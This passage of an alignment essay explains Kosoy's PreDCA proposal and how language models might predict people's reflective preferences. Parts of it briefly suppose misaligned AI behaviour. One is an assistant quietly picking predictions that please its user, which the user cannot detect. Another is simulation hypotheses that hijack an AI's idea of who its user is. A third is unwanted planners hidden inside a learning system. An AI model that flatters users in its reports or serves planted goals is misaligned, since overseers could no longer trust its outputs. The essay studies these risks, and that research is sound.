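PreDCA relies on a theory that extends infra-Bayesianism to physical worlds, which Kosoy discussed with Filan (2022) in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Each hypothesis describes the whole universe from the outside, with the AI as one part of it. A hypothesis also covers the results of calculations, which lets the AI test whether a program is running somewhere. The AI supposes that the program gave a different result and checks whether the physical world would look different. For example, if 2 + 2 came to 5, some shop receipts would show a different total, so the tills in those shops must be doing addition.

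The AI then proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for running programs that behave like agents, meaning that they are good at achieving some fairly simple goal.
2. It picks out its *precursors*, which are agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. The woman who switched it on is one. So is her cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and so are any aliens who could have invaded Earth but didn't.
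3. It classifies the precursors to find its user. It could use a rough scientific model of what humans are like, or look for the agent with the closest causal connection to it.
4. It works out the user's utility function and acts to maximize it.

To infer a utility function, the AI considers how well the user does by each possible goal, compared with an agent that acts at random:

agency score = −log₂(share of random policies that do at least as well as the user)

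It then subtracts the length in bits of the shortest description of the goal. Without this penalty, the best explanation of anyone's behavior would be that they wanted to do exactly what they did.

In an earlier example, a researcher skipped a tedious safety check on 80 evenings out of 100, and her choices alone couldn't show whether she was lazy or just tired. Someone who flipped a coin each evening would have about a 1 in 1.8 billion chance of skipping the check at least 80 times, so the goal "skip the check" scores about 31 bits. Almost every coin-flipper would run the check at least 20 times, so "run the check" scores nearly zero.

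Because PreDCA assumes that people do better than chance at achieving their true goals, the AI would never infer from a person's behavior that she wants the opposite of everything she does. But the same assumption leads the AI to conclude that the tired researcher wants to skip her checks. It could find a better explanation only if another simple goal, such as protecting her project while getting enough sleep, accounted for much more of her behavior.

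The choice of random policies matters too. If every sequence of actions is equally likely, and the AI has watched someone for long enough, the best-scoring goal might be "act exactly as this brain would", because describing the brain takes a fixed number of bits while the score for imitating it rises with every action. Making simpler policies more likely fixes this, but may cause another problem. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that a program that searches systematically for the best action can be very short. Such programs would then be common among the random policies, and a powerful agent might not stand out from them. Kosoy replied that her measure is a simplified model, and that a realistic one would also have to count a program's computing time.

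### What PreDCA protects and what it leaves out

PreDCA is meant to remove the incentive for corruption. It has no reward signal to tamper with, and it uses only the goals the user had before the AI existed, so the AI gains nothing by manipulating her afterwards.

But this also means that PreDCA extrapolates little. The user's goals include learning more or becoming a better person only if she already had such wishes and her behavior revealed them. If she later changes her mind for good reasons, the AI would still serve her earlier goals. The AI could combine the goals of many people, but it might then make their present moral errors permanent, which CEV was supposed to prevent.

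Kosoy acknowledges other weaknesses. The definition of a precursor may have serious gaps, and she has no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier, because this requires knowledge from outside computer science. Once the AI is confident it has identified its user and her goals, it will defer to the user only as far as those goals require. Kosoy suggests combining the method with her Hippocratic principle to avoid catastrophic mistakes, and using tools that let people inspect the AI's reasoning.

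The underlying theory also has a problem with ordinary human values. Its monotonicity principle roughly means that an agent can't consider the running of a particular calculation bad in itself. Yet if pain is a calculation in the brain, most people do consider some calculations bad. In a later comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

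In 2023, Kosoy renamed a later version of the method *Physicalist Superimitation*. She was fairly optimistic that her research program would lead to a solution, but much less sure it would arrive in time, and said most of the work was still ahead. Her spouse, Marcus Ogren, reviewed the program and considered the method mainly a proof of concept. He expected some variant could eventually become a provably safe AI, given enough time and some assumptions about human psychology. She has since published further results on the mathematics of learning, including a proven regret bound for hypotheses that leave some probabilities open. These results support the foundations but don't supply the missing classifier.

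### Hypotheses that manipulate the answer

All these definitions depend on the AI having the right model of the world. An AI that prefers simple hypotheses might come to believe that it is in a simulation run by beings with plans of their own. This could happen even if no such beings exist, as long as the hypothesis explains the AI's observations and is simple enough to get a lot of weight.

Suppose it takes 500 bits to describe our universe, and another 200 to specify which part of it produces the AI's camera images. A universe whose inhabitants run a simulation that deliberately feeds those images to an AI might take only 650 bits in all. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, the simulation hypothesis gets 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times as much weight as the true one. Under QACI, the simulators could then supply the researcher's replies, and under PreDCA, they might count as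 the user.

Describing the universe from the outside removes the extra 200 bits, because the AI no longer treats its own camera as special. In this example, the true hypothesis would then be 150 bits shorter than the simulation hypothesis. Kosoy also proposed discarding any hypothesis in which the AI has a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. This safeguard depends on the classifier that nobody has built yet.

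She has also suggested that this filter might be unnecessary. If an AI and its user live in the same world, can each see what the other sees, and start from similar beliefs, they may be bound to reach similar conclusions. Any simulation good enough to fool the AI would have to contain the user too, so the user would have the same reason to believe in it. The AI could then accept only hypotheses that the user should also accept, and in those she would still be the user. This is a conjecture, though, and a proof would be circular if it required the AI and the user to have similar goals already.

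In Christiano's construction, this problem arises in the model of the person. Cohen and colleagues' result about imitation suggests that a fairly simple model could fit all of the brain data and still behave differently from the person in a new situation. The construction puts the model in a very unfamiliar situation, where it wakes up alone with an infinite computer.

Even a perfect definition would leave the problem of inner alignment, because developers can't simply insert a formula as a trained network's goal. PreDCA requires an AI designed to learn hypotheses and then calculate the best action from them. Kosoy expects that any unwanted planner in such a system would have to take the form of a bad hypothesis, which the same protections could catch. That doesn't help developers whose systems don't clearly separate learning about the world from choosing what to do.

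### Predicting reflection with language models

Language models are a much cruder substitute for these hypotheticals. Developers already train them on many human judgments about which answers are better. This training approximates what people prefer now, often after only a brief look at an answer. To get closer to reflective preferences, a model would have to predict how people's judgments change when they learn more and think longer.

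Researchers can test over short periods whether a model can predict how people's views change with reflection. Suppose 200 people give their views on a difficult policy, spend a week reading and arguing about it, and give their views again, and 40 of them have changed their minds. A model that sees only the first answers and the reading material has to predict the second answers. The useful measure is how well it predicts which people change their minds and in what direction. Overall accuracy could be misleading, because a model that always predicted "no change" would be right 80% of the time.

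Even after a good result, we would still have to decide which changes count. Perhaps 25 of the 40 people changed because they learned an important fact, and 15 because they wanted to agree with someone they admired. A model could predict all 40 changes, but an AI that acted on its predictions would treat the 15 people's wish to fit in as better judgment. *New metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley* tries to distinguish these kinds of change with a formal definition. It defines a brain's rational utility function as the one its own decision process would reach if it decided better while avoiding "unrelated distortions of value". A reader asked how anyone could measure what is unrelated or a distortion. Without an answer, the definition doesn't separate the 25 people from the 15.

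Longer predictions are also harder to trust. If a model predicts each week of a person's reflection correctly 95% of the time, and an error in one week makes every later week wrong too, it has a 36% chance of still being right after 20 weeks. Nobody can check a prediction about centuries of reflection against the real outcome. A model could reduce the harm by attaching probabilities to its conclusions, but only if it is well calibrated about people who have never existed. If it gave 55% to one conclusion and 45% to another, an AI that followed Yudkowsky's rule about spread would leave the question open.

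### Where an assistant of the lower grade could help

Much of the unfinished work on these proposals is mathematics and programming that people can check. An AI assistant could look for a machine-checkable proof of Kosoy's agreement conjecture. It could also build small artificial worlds where the right answer is known in advance. In one, a simulated user switches on a simulated AI while a cat sits next to the power cable, and the researcher tests whether PreDCA chooses the user. In another, the researcher hides two copies of a question file and checks which one the carver finds. This is no more dangerous than what the researcher would do alone, but a method that works in a world with a hundred programs may still fail in the real one.

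The assistant could also help with short counterfactuals. An AI that has learned to predict a researcher's next hour of work already has part of what QACI needs. The researcher can ask it to predict her reply to a question, leave the prediction unread, spend a week writing the reply herself, and then compare the two. Repeating this with her colleagues would show how quickly the predictions worsen as the questions become less familiar.

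A prediction of her thousandth week of reflection is different, because she can't write that reply herself. If the assistant has a preference about the outcome, or has merely learned which conclusions please her, it could choose among many plausible replies and she wouldn't be able to tell. So it must be *trying* to predict her accurately. The lower grade doesn't guarantee this, since it only compares the assistant's conduct with what she might have done. Keeping the assistant close to her present habits doesn't help either, because the prediction is supposed to show how she would depart from them.

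An assistant can also help the researcher examine definitions of distortion. It can list every time she has changed her mind, and show which changes a proposed definition would count as reflection and which as mere social pressure. This is useful and easy to check. But if the assistant also recommends a definition, its recommendation could shape the values of every later system, and she would have little to judge it by except values she might have to discard under that definition.

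In a staged plan, the assistant could speed up monitoring chip factories or drafting an agreement between governments. It should not decide when the reflection has gone on long enough, or whose objections can be ignored. Those decisions depend on what people are reflecting about, and an assistant that copies its user's conduct would make them for everyone else the way that user would.
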